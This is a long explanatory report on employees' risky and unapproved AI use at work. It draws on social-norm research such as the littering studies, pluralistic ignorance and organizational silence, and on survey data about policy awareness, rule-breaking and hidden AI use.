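# Social norms, written policies and risky AI use at work

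## What risky AI use is, and how norms differ from policies

Employees use artificial intelligence (AI) at work in ways their employers did not always plan. Most of the tools are chatbots, which draft, summarize and answer questions. Some are agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Many employers have written policies on which tools staff may use and for what. But an employee may never have read the policy, or may work for a firm that has none. She then goes by what her colleagues do, what her manager seems to like, and what nobody has complained about.

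Risky AI use is use of AI at work that can cause harm. It covers entering confidential data, passing on output that nobody has checked, using tools or agents that the employer has not approved, and hiding AI use from people who need to know about it. An employee who pastes a client list into a public chatbot has taken a risk even if no harm results.

### Four kinds of risky use

The most familiar risky use of AI is putting confidential data into public tools. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 executives and managers at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services. Staff at these operators had put engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions into ChatGPT and similar tools. At one operator, staff committed a privacy breach by sharing code that contained personal information. The interviewees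 mostly called the incidents minor, though they could judge only the ones they knew about. Samsung, by contrast, banned its staff from using generative AI tools after a source code leak in 2023 (Canale and Soulis, 2026, *Detecting Shadow AI*).

Unchecked output is a different problem, because the harm comes from what the chatbot produces. Staff at the Australian operators used public tools to draft reports and regulatory text and to generate training materials. A trainer at a water company might ask a chatbot for a guide to handling a treatment chemical and circulate it without checking it against the supplier's data sheet. If the guide has the wrong dose, the crew learns the wrong dose, whether or not the employer approved the chatbot.

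An unapproved agent is risky because of what it can access. Canale and Soulis define an agent as software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools to carry them out, such as a command line, a file system or a browser. An agent on an employee's laptop can reach whatever she can reach, while a chatbot in a browser window receives only what she pastes into it. If she connects an unapproved agent to her work mailbox and the shared drive so that it can prepare her meetings, she gives an unvetted supplier ongoing access to both.

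In April 2026, the cloud hosting company Vercel learned that attackers had entered some of its internal systems through an employee's AI tool. Vercel was not a customer of the tool's maker, a small firm called Context.ai, but the employee had signed up with a company Google account. *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise*, an analysis by the security company Wiz, reports that the employee had granted the tool "Allow All" permissions. Attackers broke into Context.ai and used its access to take over the employee's account, which let them into Vercel's systems. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) reports that they compromised the credentials of a limited group of customers. The AI did not malfunction, and any office app with the same permissions would have been as useful to the attackers. AI agents increase this risk because they need broad permissions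 to be useful.

None of the Australian interviewees had seen unapproved agents in their organizations, but such agents could have gone unnoticed. Canale and Soulis point out that a company's network monitoring may show only an encrypted connection to a remote service, not which program on the laptop opened it.

Concealment means deliberately not telling a manager, colleague or client that AI was involved, and disclosure means telling them. Plenty of AI use, such as having a chatbot fix commas, doesn't need to be disclosed. But suppose a junior engineer gives her supervisor a technical note that a chatbot wrote and, when he asks, says it is her own work. He knows the mistakes she usually makes and checks for those, but he has no reason to look for a plausible reference to a standard that does not exist. People have motives for hiding AI use that have little to do with malice. The Australian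 Government's *Manage unapproved AI use*, a guide for employers, mentions that some see AI use as cheating or fear looking lazy or less capable.

### Shadow AI, and whose account it is

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval or oversight. The term comes from "shadow IT", an older name for software or hardware that staff use without the IT department's consent. Some definitions add that the employer does not know about the use. The law firm CMS's *Shadow AI* (2026), for example, defines it as use without the employer's "knowledge, approval, or oversight". This is a poor criterion because employers can know about unapproved use. One Australian manager knew that staff were using public tools and expected to block them only once the company had an approved replacement.

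Shadow AI and risky AI use overlap but are not the same. An employee who forwards an unread summary from a company-approved chatbot is taking a risk without using shadow AI. It is also not always clear what counts as shadow AI. Interviewees told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that software suppliers had switched on AI features in products the company had approved long before, so staff were using approved software in ways nobody had assessed.

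Much shadow AI runs through consumer accounts. An individual opens one of these, free or for a monthly fee, and accepts the provider's standard terms. An employer-managed account belongs to a workspace that the employer has contracted for and that its administrators run. Data handling differs between the two contracts, even if the chatbot is the same.

OpenAI may train its models on conversations from personal ChatGPT plans (Free, Plus and Pro) unless the user turns this off, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. By default, it does not train on conversations from business and enterprise workspaces. OpenAI's staff and contractors may read consumer conversations for a few listed purposes, such as investigating abuse, and the company asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed. Human reviewers read some chats from Google's consumer Gemini apps. According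 to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google keeps those chats for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes their history. Google promises employers with a qualifying Workspace subscription no human review and no training outside their own domain without permission. Their administrators decide how long the Gemini app saves conversations and have audit logs.

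Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, lets consumers choose whether their chats are used for training. If they allow it, Anthropic may keep their chats in de-identified form for up to five years, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. An employee can therefore reduce the risk of using a personal account by changing her settings, but her employer still has no log of what she entered and no way to delete it, and she keeps the conversations when she changes jobs. Even with a managed business account, Anthropic may keep chats for up to two years if its systems flag them as violating its usage policy, as it may with a consumer account.

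Bradley Heppner, a financial executive charged with securities fraud, used Claude to work on his defence. In February 2026 the American judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect the resulting documents, partly because Anthropic's consumer privacy policy permits data collection, training and disclosure to government authorities, so Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, accept the outcome, since Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's counsel had not told him to use it. They reject the reasoning about confidentiality, because Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 have similar terms and few users read any of them. If they are right about the similarity, moving to a managed account would not by itself satisfy Rakoff's test. The ruling concerns a criminal defendant and comes from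 a single trial court, but a company lawyer would still want to know which account a colleague used for a privileged document.

### One contract, one policy, two norms

Suppose a procurement officer has to summarize a confidential supply contract before a three o'clock meeting. A rule on her company's intranet says that confidential documents may go only into the company's managed chatbot workspace, but nobody on her team has read it. She has seen the two colleagues nearest her paste documents into ChatGPT, using what she believes are their personal accounts. Last month her manager thanked one of them for a very quick summary in front of everybody.

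The rule on the intranet is a written policy, which is an employer's or client's explicit rule on which AI tools, data and tasks it allows. It exists whether or not she has heard of it. A descriptive norm is what people believe others in their group actually do. She believes that people on this team use personal accounts. An injunctive norm is what people believe others in their group approve or disapprove of. She believes the manager and the team would be fine with her using one too, and might be irritated if she held up the meeting to ask.

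The distinction between the two norms goes back to *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990), a study of littering in public places. Earlier research had given mixed answers on whether norms explain behaviour. Cialdini and colleagues argued that norms have a substantial effect, but that researchers would see it only if they separated what most people do from what most people approve of, since the two can conflict. In the procurement office, the two norms agree with each other and conflict with the policy. If the colleagues used personal accounts but joked that the legal department would have a fit, the officer would learn that the practice is common but that people disapprove of it. She might still do it, or she might ask the legal department first.

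Norms in this sense are beliefs about what others do or approve of. People misperceive a norm when they overestimate or underestimate how common or accepted a behavior is. The colleagues may have been logged in to the managed workspace, and the manager may not know which account produced the summary she praised. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a team privately object to a practice, but each assumes the others are comfortable with it. Organizational silence, in which employees widely withhold concerns because speaking up seems risky or useless, leaves such errors uncorrected.

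People seem to rely on descriptive norms most when a situation is new and they have little guidance. *Behavioral contagion on social media*, a paper on how much people reveal about themselves online, describes these norms as a shortcut for such situations. AI use at work fits this description well, but only evidence from workplaces can show whether employees handling a confidential contract behave like people posting on social media.

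Policies and norms also differ in how an employer can change them. A company can publish a policy in an afternoon, but it can only try to shift a norm, for example by having a senior manager say openly which AI account she uses and why. A policy may also shift the injunctive norm if people read it and take it as a sign of what their colleagues and managers really want. It probably will not if they think it exists only for legal reasons.

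### No rule, an unknown rule, a broken rule

Suppose the officer pastes the contract into her personal account. If the company's monitoring software catches this, it records that a document went to an unapproved service. The same entry could come from three situations that call for different responses.

Her employer might have no rule. Several of the organizations that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied had none when public chatbots arrived, and some still had no training on unapproved use. Staff there relied on their own judgement. Disciplining her would make no sense, since she has broken no rule. The remedy is for someone to decide what the company wants (which tools, which data, which tasks, whom to tell) and write it down.

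In other cases, a rule exists but the employee does not know it or cannot tell what it means, as in the office described above. The Australian interviewees attributed most of their incidents to this. People did not realize what counted as sensitive information when using a chatbot, or were unsure which tools the company had sanctioned. Adding another rule would not help them. If the employee has never seen the existing rule, she needs to see it when she is making the decision. One operator used a warning screen telling staff not to share sensitive data. If she has read the rule and still cannot tell whether "confidential information" includes a contract with the prices blacked out, the rule needs to be rewritten with examples.

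She may instead know the rule and break it. Reminding her of it is then close to useless, and the right response depends on her reason. *Shadow IT*, guidance on unapproved technology from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, holds that staff usually go around the rules because they are struggling to do a task with the tools they have been given. If the approved chatbot rejects files as long as her contract, the company should fix that. Simon B's *Spotlight on shadow IT* (2023), an article for the same agency, adds that staff should be able to say openly when a policy is stopping them from working. But the approved chatbot may work well, and she may have noticed that everyone uses personal accounts and that nothing has happened to any of them. A better tool would not change that belief, but enforcement might. So might a norm-based intervention, which tries to change behaviour by changing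 what people believe others do or approve of.

Employers often hope to skip this diagnosis by blocking the tools. The one Australian operator that reported no shadow AI credited early and comprehensive blocking. Other interviewees doubted that blocking works, because staff can photograph a screen or use their own phones, and then "we can't see it at all". The same objection applies to the operator that reported no shadow AI, because blocking would remove it from the operator's records even if staff still used it on their phones.

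These situations are hard to tell apart, partly because they change over time. One interviewee's company wrote its policies after staff had already started using ChatGPT, and "the inertia of that has continued", so people who had broken no rule at first were later breaking one by doing the same thing. The testimony is also weak evidence, because the interviewees were leaders describing their staff, and an employee who has just been caught by a manager has good reason to say that she did not know.

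The first question is how employees infer which AI use is acceptable when the rule is missing, unread or widely ignored. The second is whether changing what employees believe about one another makes AI use safer than writing rules does. Answering the second requires measuring whether employees put fewer contracts into personal accounts, check more output before it goes out, and disclose more of their AI use to the people relying on the output. A rise in the number of staff using the approved chatbot shows adoption rather than safety, because the procurement officer could switch to it, follow the whole policy, and still send her manager a summary that leaves out the termination clause.

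## How people infer rules from what others do and do not say

The procurement officer used two colleagues' screens and a word of thanks from her manager to guess what her team accepts. Psychologists have studied guesses like hers since the 1920s, mostly by questioning students and watching passers-by. The classic studies help explain how such guesses form and go wrong, but none involved AI, so employers can't use them to estimate how often this happens with chatbots.

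### Which norm people follow

Cialdini and colleagues held that a norm guides people mainly when something has drawn their attention to it, and they tested this with littering. Almost everyone disapproves of littering, so in a littered place the descriptive norm and the injunctive norm conflict.

The researchers began in a hospital parking garage, where they put a handbill on the windshield of every car and watched what 139 returning visitors did with it. The garage had no bins. The researchers covered the floor with rubbish at some hours and cleaned it at others. When the floor was dirty, 41% of visitors dropped the handbill, compared with 11% when it was clean.

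Some visitors had also just seen a stranger, who worked for the researchers, drop a handbill in front of them. This raised littering on the dirty floor from 32% to 54% but lowered it on the clean floor from 14% to 6%, which simple imitation would not explain. Cialdini and colleagues proposed that the falling handbill made visitors look at the floor, and that they then did what most people seemed to have done there.

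The fall in littering on the clean floor was too small to be statistically reliable, so the researchers tested for it again with 484 residents of a women's dormitory who found fliers in their mailboxes. When the floor was spotless, 10.7% dropped the flier. When it held one conspicuous piece of litter, a hollowed-out watermelon rind, 3.6% did, and when rubbish covered it, 26.7% did. A later replication casts doubt on the watermelon result. According to FORRT's teaching chapter *Social Norms*, the state of the floor still mattered, but even a single piece of litter could lead people to drop more. So an employer should not count on one visible breach to remind a careful office of its standards.

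The most useful of these experiments for understanding workplaces began by accident, when wind blew the rubbish in the garage against a wall as if someone had swept it there, and almost nobody added to it. The researchers then compared scattered litter with the same litter swept into three piles. Among visitors who had seen the stranger drop a handbill, 45% littered when the rubbish was scattered and 18% when it was in piles. In both cases visitors could see that many people littered, but the piles were also a sign that somebody minded. In a further study at a library, visitors dropped 10% of the handbills with a message against littering and 25% of those with an invitation to an art museum.

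Ten years later, Cialdini and colleagues ran three more experiments, with 552 adults, and again found that people followed the norm against littering only when something had focused them on it. They acknowledged that in their original field studies they could not check what visitors were paying attention to. A lone piece of litter might have reminded people of society's disapproval rather than of how clean everyone else had kept the place.

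In an office, a shared folder full of chatbot summaries resembles the scattered rubbish. If a colleague has commented on one of them, asking the writer to leave out the client's name next time, the folder is closer to the swept piles. A newcomer can learn from it that people use chatbots here and that someone cares how. But the visitors already knew that littering was wrong and needed only a reminder, whereas an employee may not know what her colleagues think of pasting a contract into ChatGPT. She has to work out the injunctive norm too, and often her only evidence is that nobody has complained.

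### How a group misjudges itself

In 1926, the psychologist Floyd Allport and his student Daniel Katz surveyed Syracuse University's students anonymously about matters such as religion, cheating and fraternities. When asked which kinds of people they would keep out of their fraternities and rooming houses, no more than 5% were willing to admit Black students. Fraternity members often attributed such exclusions to public opinion and the reputation of the house, not to their own feelings. In *Students' Attitudes* (1931), Katz and Allport used the phrase "pluralistic ignorance" for a community whose members do not know what the others actually feel and think. They argued that people in such a community easily come to believe that everyone shares a particular attitude, and that this belief strengthens the attitude.

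*A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) presents the fraternity findings as a case of mass error, in which most white members had no personal objection to admitting minorities but kept voting to exclude them because they wrongly thought they were alone in this. Katz and Allport were less certain. They called their interpretations "somewhat hypothetical" and raised the possibility that a member who blamed the group was rationalizing his own prejudice. Similarly, an employee who says that everyone on her team uses a personal account may be describing the belief that led her to use one, or excusing something she would have done anyway.

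Katz and Allport also asked about cribbing (cheating in academic work), which is probably their closest match to passing off a chatbot's text as one's own. Here too, they thought the belief that everyone did it probably reinforced the practice.

The best-known demonstration of pluralistic ignorance is a 1993 study by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, in which 132 Princeton undergraduates rated how comfortable they and the average student were with drinking on campus. On an 11-point scale, they gave themselves 5.3 on average and the average student 7.0. If the sample was typical, the students overestimated how comfortable the average student was. Prentice and Miller also followed students over a semester. Men's attitudes moved toward the norm they perceived, while women's did not, according to *Pluralistic ignorance*, a short reference entry from The Behavioral Scientist. The finding for men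 suggests that a mistaken belief about a group can become true over time as its members conform to it.

Students also had something to gain from fitting in. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing pluralistic ignorance*, cite research in which students who binge-drank neither too often nor too seldom had closer and more open relationships with their peers. They take this as a sign that social influence pushes students' behaviour toward the norm over time. Similarly, an employee who joins in with the team's shortcuts may have closer relationships with colleagues than one who keeps asking about data protection.

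Prentice and Miller's result does not explain why intelligent people who see one another every day would misjudge one another. Miller's review gives different explanations for large and small groups. In a large group, nobody can observe everyone, so people judge by the members they notice. Researchers found that prison guards and inmates each thought their peers were more hostile to the other side than those peers really were, partly because the hardliners appointed themselves spokesmen. In a company of 2,000, the person who posts a new prompt in the AI channel every morning and the person who writes furious replies are just as unrepresentative.

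Even in a small group, where people can see everybody, they can misread each other because they feel their own embarrassment but have to guess at everyone else's. Miller gives the example of a lecture that nobody understands. Each student keeps his hand down for fear of asking a stupid question, but assumes the others keep theirs down because they follow the argument. In an experiment Miller ran with Cathy McFarland, participants who stayed confused because they were too embarrassed to ask for help thought the others had not asked because they were not confused.

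They also overestimate how plainly their feelings show. Miller cites research in which managers overestimated how clear their negative feedback was, but not their positive feedback. If the procurement manager raised an eyebrow at the very quick summary before thanking its author, she may believe the team knows she has doubts, even though they remember her thanks instead.

Miller argues that only a group can be pluralistically ignorant. One worker who misjudges her colleagues has misperceived a norm, and a single conversation might correct her. If most of the team share the error, she may hear the same wrong answer from everyone she asks. Halbesleben and Buckley (2004), in *Pluralistic ignorance*, wrote that the concept was more than 75 years old but had only recently reached management research. They still listed applications from business ethics to burnout.

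### Why nobody corrects the mistake

One sentence in a team meeting could correct many of these errors. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, who introduced the term organizational silence in 2000, asked why employees so rarely speak up. They begin with a version of "The Emperor's New Clothes" in which staff compliment a naked chief executive's outfit and admit the truth only in private. They attribute the silence mainly to the organization. They argue that managers who fear criticism, or who think they know best, create workplaces with few ways to report problems. Employees then talk to one another and come to share the belief that speaking up is unwise.

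NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken's short account for general readers, cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly. It also reports that 85% of the working MBA students they had interviewed had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. That figure appears to come from a sample of 40, because the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*, a summary of their 2003 interview study, gives the same percentage for 40 full-time employees, or about 34 people. The figure is good evidence that the experience is common among such employees, but it is little evidence of how often a given concern goes unspoken.

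Employees may hold back even from a good manager because of beliefs they take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. Detert and Edmondson (2011, *Implicit Voice Theories*) call these beliefs implicit voice theories. In interviews at a large corporation, they found such beliefs behind employees' reluctance to make even suggestions meant to help the company. Three further survey studies examined how common these beliefs are and whether they help to predict silence.

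Detert and Edmondson identified five common assumptions about speaking up at work. Employees assume that criticizing a procedure will offend the boss who is attached to it, that they need solid data or a solution before they raise a problem, that they must not go over the boss's head, that they must not embarrass the boss in public, and that speaking up will damage their careers. Many do not experience these assumptions as fear. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as writing that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place".

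Employees who believe it is risky to ask awkward questions keep that belief because they don't test it. An employee who never asks her manager whether the team may use personal AI accounts never learns how the manager would have answered. The belief is sometimes correct, since some managers punish awkward questions. But an employee can also carry it over from an earlier job and stay quiet with a manager who would have welcomed the question.

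### From one guess to a team habit

Together, these findings suggest how a practice that nobody decided on can become the rule in a team. Suppose a new buyer in the procurement office has to summarize a confidential tender in his first week and doesn't know whether he may use a chatbot. He could search the intranet, but the tender is due and his colleagues seem to know what they are doing, so he watches them.

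A newcomer can see when colleagues use ChatGPT but not when they decide against it. He notices two colleagues pasting documents into it. A third considered doing so last week but typed her own summary instead, which from the next desk looked like ordinary typing. A team in which most people hold back can therefore look to him like one in which most people paste.

Next he notices that nobody objects and assumes that nobody minds. But the third colleague may mind a good deal and think it is not her place to say so, and the manager may not have noticed. The new employee feels uneasy himself but blames this on being new, much as the confused student blames his own silence on embarrassment, so he pastes the tender.

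The next person to join sees three users and still no complaints. This looks like stronger evidence that the team approves, but it adds no new information about the team's views, because the third user was only copying the other two. Economists call such a chain an informational cascade. It can also reassure the first two users, if they had doubts, because a new colleague from another company does the same.

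Miller describes two possible outcomes. People may come to approve of what they had only pretended to accept, as the Princeton men seem to have done, which makes the misperceived norm a real one. Or they may go along with it and feel increasingly estranged from the group. A frank conversation could still end the practice in the second case, but it would only confirm the practice once people approve of it.

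The classic studies support the separate steps in this process. The litter experiments show that people take cues from what others have done, and the classroom research shows that they misread silence. None of these studies followed the whole process in an office, which has interruptions that a parking garage lacks, such as a compliance officer walking past.

### A worked example with invented numbers

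A small model shows how the same silence can lead to different kinds of risky AI use. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any workplace. Suppose a worker gains 3 points from using AI in a certain way, and expects to lose 10 points multiplied by the share of colleagues who she believes disapprove. She acts when

3 > 10 × believed share of disapproving colleagues.

She therefore acts whenever she believes that fewer than 30% disapprove.

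In case A, an employee is deciding whether to paste client data into a public chatbot. Privately, 70% of her colleagues disapprove, but nobody says so, and she believes that none do. She expects to gain 3 and lose nothing, so she pastes the data. If she had known the true figure, she would have expected to lose 7 and would not have pasted it.

In case B, the act is using AI carefully and openly, which means taking out names, checking every figure and telling colleagues what she did. Only 20% of her colleagues disapprove of this, but she believes 80% do. She therefore expects to lose 8 points and gain 3 by being open, so she keeps using AI and hides it. If she had known the true figure, she would have expected to lose only 2 points and would have told them. Her supervisor now reviews her work without knowing that she used a chatbot.

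Nobody in either team says what they think. The model takes her beliefs as given, so it does not explain why she would read this silence as approval in A and as disapproval in B. Her reading probably depends on what she can see. In A, colleagues paste openly and nobody complains, which looks like consent. In B, the other careful users also hide their use, so she never sees anyone use AI openly and concludes that it is not acceptable there.

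The threshold also means that a wrong estimate does not always change what a worker does. If 10% of colleagues disapprove and she believes that none do, she acts just as she would have with the correct figure. For the same reason, correcting her estimate may not change her behavior. A worker in case A who revises her estimate from 0% to 25% still pastes, and one in case B who revises hers from 80% to 40% still hides. This is a concern for attempts to correct misperceived norms, since Miller notes that people who accept such a correction rarely move all the way to the true figure. On the other hand, a few colleagues speaking up can be enough to change what she does. If seven of the ten colleagues of the worker in case A disapprove, but she counts only those who have objected aloud, three objections would bring her estimate to 30%, where the gain no longer exceeds the loss.

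The model accounts for colleagues' disapproval but not for the client. If all ten colleagues sincerely approved of pasting client data, the worker would judge their opinion correctly and paste the data, which would be just as exposed. Correcting people's beliefs about a group's opinion therefore makes AI use safer only when the group is more cautious than they thought.

### What would refute this account

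This account is easy to fit to any behavior after the fact. If workers can take silence as consent in one office and as disapproval in another, the account can explain both a worker who pastes material into an AI tool and one who hides their AI use. Miller similarly complains that researchers across the field mostly stumble on pluralistic ignorance and use it to explain what they have found, but seldom predict where it will appear. To test the account, researchers would have to record what employees believe about their colleagues before looking at what those employees do.

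They might then find that the beliefs are accurate. Miller says that people are, in the aggregate, very good at estimating how common attitudes and actions are. Evidence from students seems to conflict with this. *Young people's overestimation of peer substance use* mentions a nationwide American study in which 71% of students overestimated how much their peers drank. But closeness seems to matter. *Using social network analysis to examine alcohol use among adults*, a systematic review, includes a study of 108 students living on a campus who judged their named friends' drinking accurately but overestimated that of other people in their residence hall. Six colleagues who have lunch together every day may be more like the friends than the other residents. Pluralistic ignorance might then explain little about small teams and more about what staff believe goes on in other departments.

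*The Illusion of Disapproval* (2026), a study of attitudes to tattooed teachers, points out that researchers must compare what people privately think with what they attribute to the group to tell whether they perceive a norm accurately. The private answers are less reliable. In a 2015 survey described on Reed College's page *Pluralistic Ignorance*, students at the college rated their own cheating over the past year at 0.94 on a frequency scale and that of most students at 1.86. They may have overestimated other students' cheating, or they may have understated their own, in which case their guesses about others could have been right. Employees who under-report what they paste into chatbots would produce the same gap, and a researcher could mistake an accurate estimate of colleagues' behaviour for a misperceived norm.

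The account would also fail if rule-breaking did not vary with these beliefs. If workers who think no colleague minds pasted client data into AI tools as often as workers who think 80% of colleagues mind, deadlines, poor approved tools or ignorance of the risk would be better explanations. Telling people what their colleagues really think would not help.

If workers who believe their colleagues paste contracts into AI tools also do it themselves, that alone would not show that the belief leads to the pasting. In the campus study, students who misjudged their peers' drinking also drank differently themselves, but the researchers measured both at the same time. Katz and Allport's suspicion applies here because a worker who pastes contracts to save time has a motive to decide afterwards that everybody does it. The Princeton research followed students over time, and only the men moved toward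 the norm they perceived. To find out which comes first, researchers would have to change what some workers believe about their colleagues, leave others alone, and see whether the pasting changes.

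## Surveys of policy awareness, hidden use and managers' signals

To test whether norms govern AI use, researchers need to know what rules employees think apply to them, what employees think their colleagues do and approve of, and what employees do themselves. Pollsters have asked tens of thousands of employees about the rules and their own conduct, but seldom about what their colleagues approve of. Most of these surveys came from companies that sell software or advice, and nearly all the figures are self-reported.

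### Who knows of a rule

The largest survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. More than 32,000 of them were workers.

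About 34% of surveyed employees said their organization had a policy or guidance for using generative AI, 6% said it had a ban, 41% said it had neither, and 19% did not know. Among employees who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer (they could choose both).

Wakefield Research surveyed 1,250 office workers for PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT operations, between 9 and 20 April 2026. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) reports that 86% believed their company had formal AI policies, much higher than the 40% in the earlier survey. Much of the difference probably comes from who answered. Wakefield surveyed people only in Australia, Japan, the UK and the US, and only at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, which usually have a legal department to write such policies. The respondents also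 answered more than a year later. Employees can know that a policy exists without knowing what it says, and 29% of those who used AI for work were unsure whether their company permitted it at all.

*Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) describes interviews with employees in eleven teams of one software company between July and September 2026. The interviewer asked 65 of them whether they knew of any policy on AI tools and data handling. Of these, 41 knew of none, 18 knew of one but were unclear on the details, and 6 said they knew it and followed it. The heaviest users knew little more than the others. Among them, 31 of 36 were unaware of a policy or unclear on its details, compared with 28 of the other 29.

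The 41 may have been right, because Verì did not establish whether a policy existed. The form offered only those three answers, and none fit an employee who knew the policy and ignored it. Such an employee had a reason to say she was unclear on the details, because the interviewer was a fellow employee working on a study the company had commissioned. The remaining 33 employees, who formed one team, filled in an older form without the policy question. That team had the most frequent users, and 32 of its members said their AI tools could act on their files, for example by editing them or running commands. So the study has no data on policy awareness for the people whose AI use probably carried the most risk.

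Gallup's results on a related question show how much the answer options matter. For a time, Gallup asked US employees whether their organization had implemented AI without offering a "don't know" option, and the share answering yes rose from 33% in May 2024 to 44% in May 2025. When Gallup added the option, 26% of employees without managerial duties chose it, compared with 16% of managers and 7% of leaders. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 47% said their organization had integrated AI and one in five were still unsure. Leaders who know what their company has introduced may overestimate how much their staff have heard about it, including the rules.

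Gallup's figures are a good guide to how common AI is at work, but they don't measure how safely people use it. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that in February 2026, half of 23,717 US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few times a week and 13% daily.

### Who breaks the rules

In the University of Melbourne and KPMG study, 44% of AI users had used AI in ways that broke policies or guidelines, 48% had uploaded company information to a public tool, and 56% had used AI without knowing whether their employer allowed it. Two-thirds had relied on AI output without evaluating it. These figures count everyone who did not answer "never", including people who answered "rarely". Counting only people who did these things at least sometimes, 31% broke policy and 34% uploaded company information.

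The researchers then compared employees by what they had said about their employer's policy. Rule-breaking and risky uploads were most common among those who reported a ban on generative AI (67%), followed by those who reported a guiding policy (56%), those who did not know whether there was a policy (38%) and those who said there was none (33%). The researchers cautiously conclude that bans may be ineffective and that having a policy does not guarantee compliance.

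The gap is not enough to conclude that policies make matters worse. Part of it is probably an artefact, since an employee whose company has no policy cannot break one. Companies that handle a lot of sensitive data, or have already had a leak, are also more likely to write a policy. And because the question is about whether someone has ever done something, the answer depends on how often she uses AI as well as on how careful she is.

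An invented example shows how much this last point can matter. Suppose an employee in a company without a policy uses AI for 12 tasks a year, with a 3% chance each time that she uploads something sensitive. Her chance of at least one such upload in a year is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31%. In a company with a good policy, employees feel freer to use AI and do so for 50 tasks a year, but the chance per task is only 1.5%. The chance of at least one upload is then 1 − 0.985⁵⁰, or about 53%. These results are close to the real 33% and 56%, even though the imaginary policy halved the risk of each use. The company with the policy also leaks more in total, with 0.75 expected uploads per employee instead of 0.36. A policy can make each use safer and still leave the company more exposed if it also encourages people to use AI more.

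In the PagerDuty survey, 66% said they had used AI tools at work that they believed company policy did not permit. Janke describes this once as a share of all office professionals and once as a share of those who had used AI. If the second description is right, the share of all respondents would be somewhat lower. The figure was 72% in organizations with 1,500 or more employees, but a smaller share of workers there had entered customer data into public AI tools (27%, compared with 40% in smaller organizations). Large companies have more rules to break, so the share of workers who report breaking them is a poor measure of harm.

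Of those who had used AI outside company policy, 53% had received informal feedback and 48% had faced formal consequences such as warnings. If these figures are right, many employees who break AI rules are corrected or disciplined, at least in large companies. The published results do not cover whether they stopped afterwards.

The survey also has one of the few findings on how employees interpret their leaders' conduct. It found that 81% believed their company applied its AI rules differently to leadership than to everyone else, as did 78% of senior leaders. An employee who believes this may reasonably conclude that the rules are negotiable, but nobody reported whether those who believed it broke the rules more often. Among those who had started using AI at work, 43% gave its growing acceptance in the workplace as a reason, nearly as many as the 45% who had seen a chance to work more efficiently.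 That fits the idea that people follow a perceived norm, although it concerns whether they use AI at all, not whether they use it in risky ways.

Lenovo, which sells computers and IT services, surveyed 6,000 full-time employees of large organizations for its 2026 research series. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports that between a fifth and a third of them used AI outside the IT department's governance. PagerDuty's figure of 66% is much higher, but it measures something different. It includes employees who tried a forbidden tool once, and Lenovo's probably doesn't. Only Lenovo's figure counts people who use a consumer chatbot every day at a company with no rule.

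Nearly half of Lenovo's respondents were highly concerned that they or a colleague would accidentally leak sensitive information through a public AI tool, and 70% said stricter policies on AI use would reassure them. Many employees are therefore more cautious in private than they might appear at work. This would be pluralistic ignorance if they also believed that their colleagues were unconcerned, but Lenovo did not ask employees how worried they thought others were.

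### How many hide their AI use

Atlassian, which makes teamwork software, surveyed 1,006 US knowledge workers between 24 April and 6 May 2026, 94% of whom had used AI in the previous month. Propeller Insights surveyed 2,037 working US adults for WalkMe, another software company, and Fortune (2026) reported the results in August. Surveys differ on whether most employees hide their AI use or are open about it.

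| Source | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Employees who use AI, 47 countries, 2024–25 | Had ever avoided revealing that they used AI | 61% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | The same | Had done so at least sometimes | 42% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | The same | Had ever presented AI content as their own | 55% |
| Janke | Office workers at large companies, four countries, 2026 | Would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk hearing that it is not allowed | 39% |
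| Fortune | Working US adults, 2026 | Had passed off AI-generated work as their own | 32.5% |
| Atlassian | US knowledge workers, 2026 | Were entirely open about AI use with managers and peers | Nearly 80% |

Atlassian also gives its own figure as "roughly 3 in 4". The University of Melbourne and KPMG's headline figure of 57% for "non-transparent" use is missing from the table and easy to misread. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that over half of employees avoid disclosing their AI use and present AI content as their own, as if the same people had done both. But at most 55% can have done both, since only 55% presented AI content as their own, and at least 61% must have done one or the other. The 57% is therefore probably an average of the two answers.

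Most of the disagreement between the 61% who hid their AI use and the 80% who are open about it comes from the wording of the questions. The Melbourne question covers even a single lapse at any time, while Atlassian's is about how a person generally behaves. Suppose the procurement officer has told her manager that she uses ChatGPT most days, but last Tuesday she sent him a summary without mentioning that ChatGPT had written it. She could truthfully report being open in Atlassian's survey and having avoided disclosure in the Melbourne one. If both figures held for a single group of workers, at least four in ten would have to be in her position. Leaving out those who hid their use only rarely lowers the 61% to 42%, which narrows the gap.

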